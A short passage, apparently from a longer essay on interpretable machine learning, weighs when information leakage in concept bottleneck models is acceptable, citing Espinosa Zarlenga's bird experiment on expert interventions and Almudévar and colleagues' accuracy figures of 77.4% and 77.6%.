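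When an expert will correct the model and important concepts are missing, Espinosa Zarlenga has the stronger case for accepting leakage. The expert supplies what the concepts can express and the model adds the rest. In his bird experiment, that combination beat the non-leaky model's best result. Intervenability is itself the goal here, because the correction is meant to improve the final answer. The model still needs tests with only one or two corrections, and on unfamiliar inputs, where leaked information may be wrong and still affect the answer after correction.

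If people want only the prediction, leakage does no harm as long as the model stays accurate on the inputs it will receive, but then they hardly need concepts. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on the bird images, an ordinary network reached 77.4% accuracy without concept annotations, and a soft bottleneck reached 77.6%.
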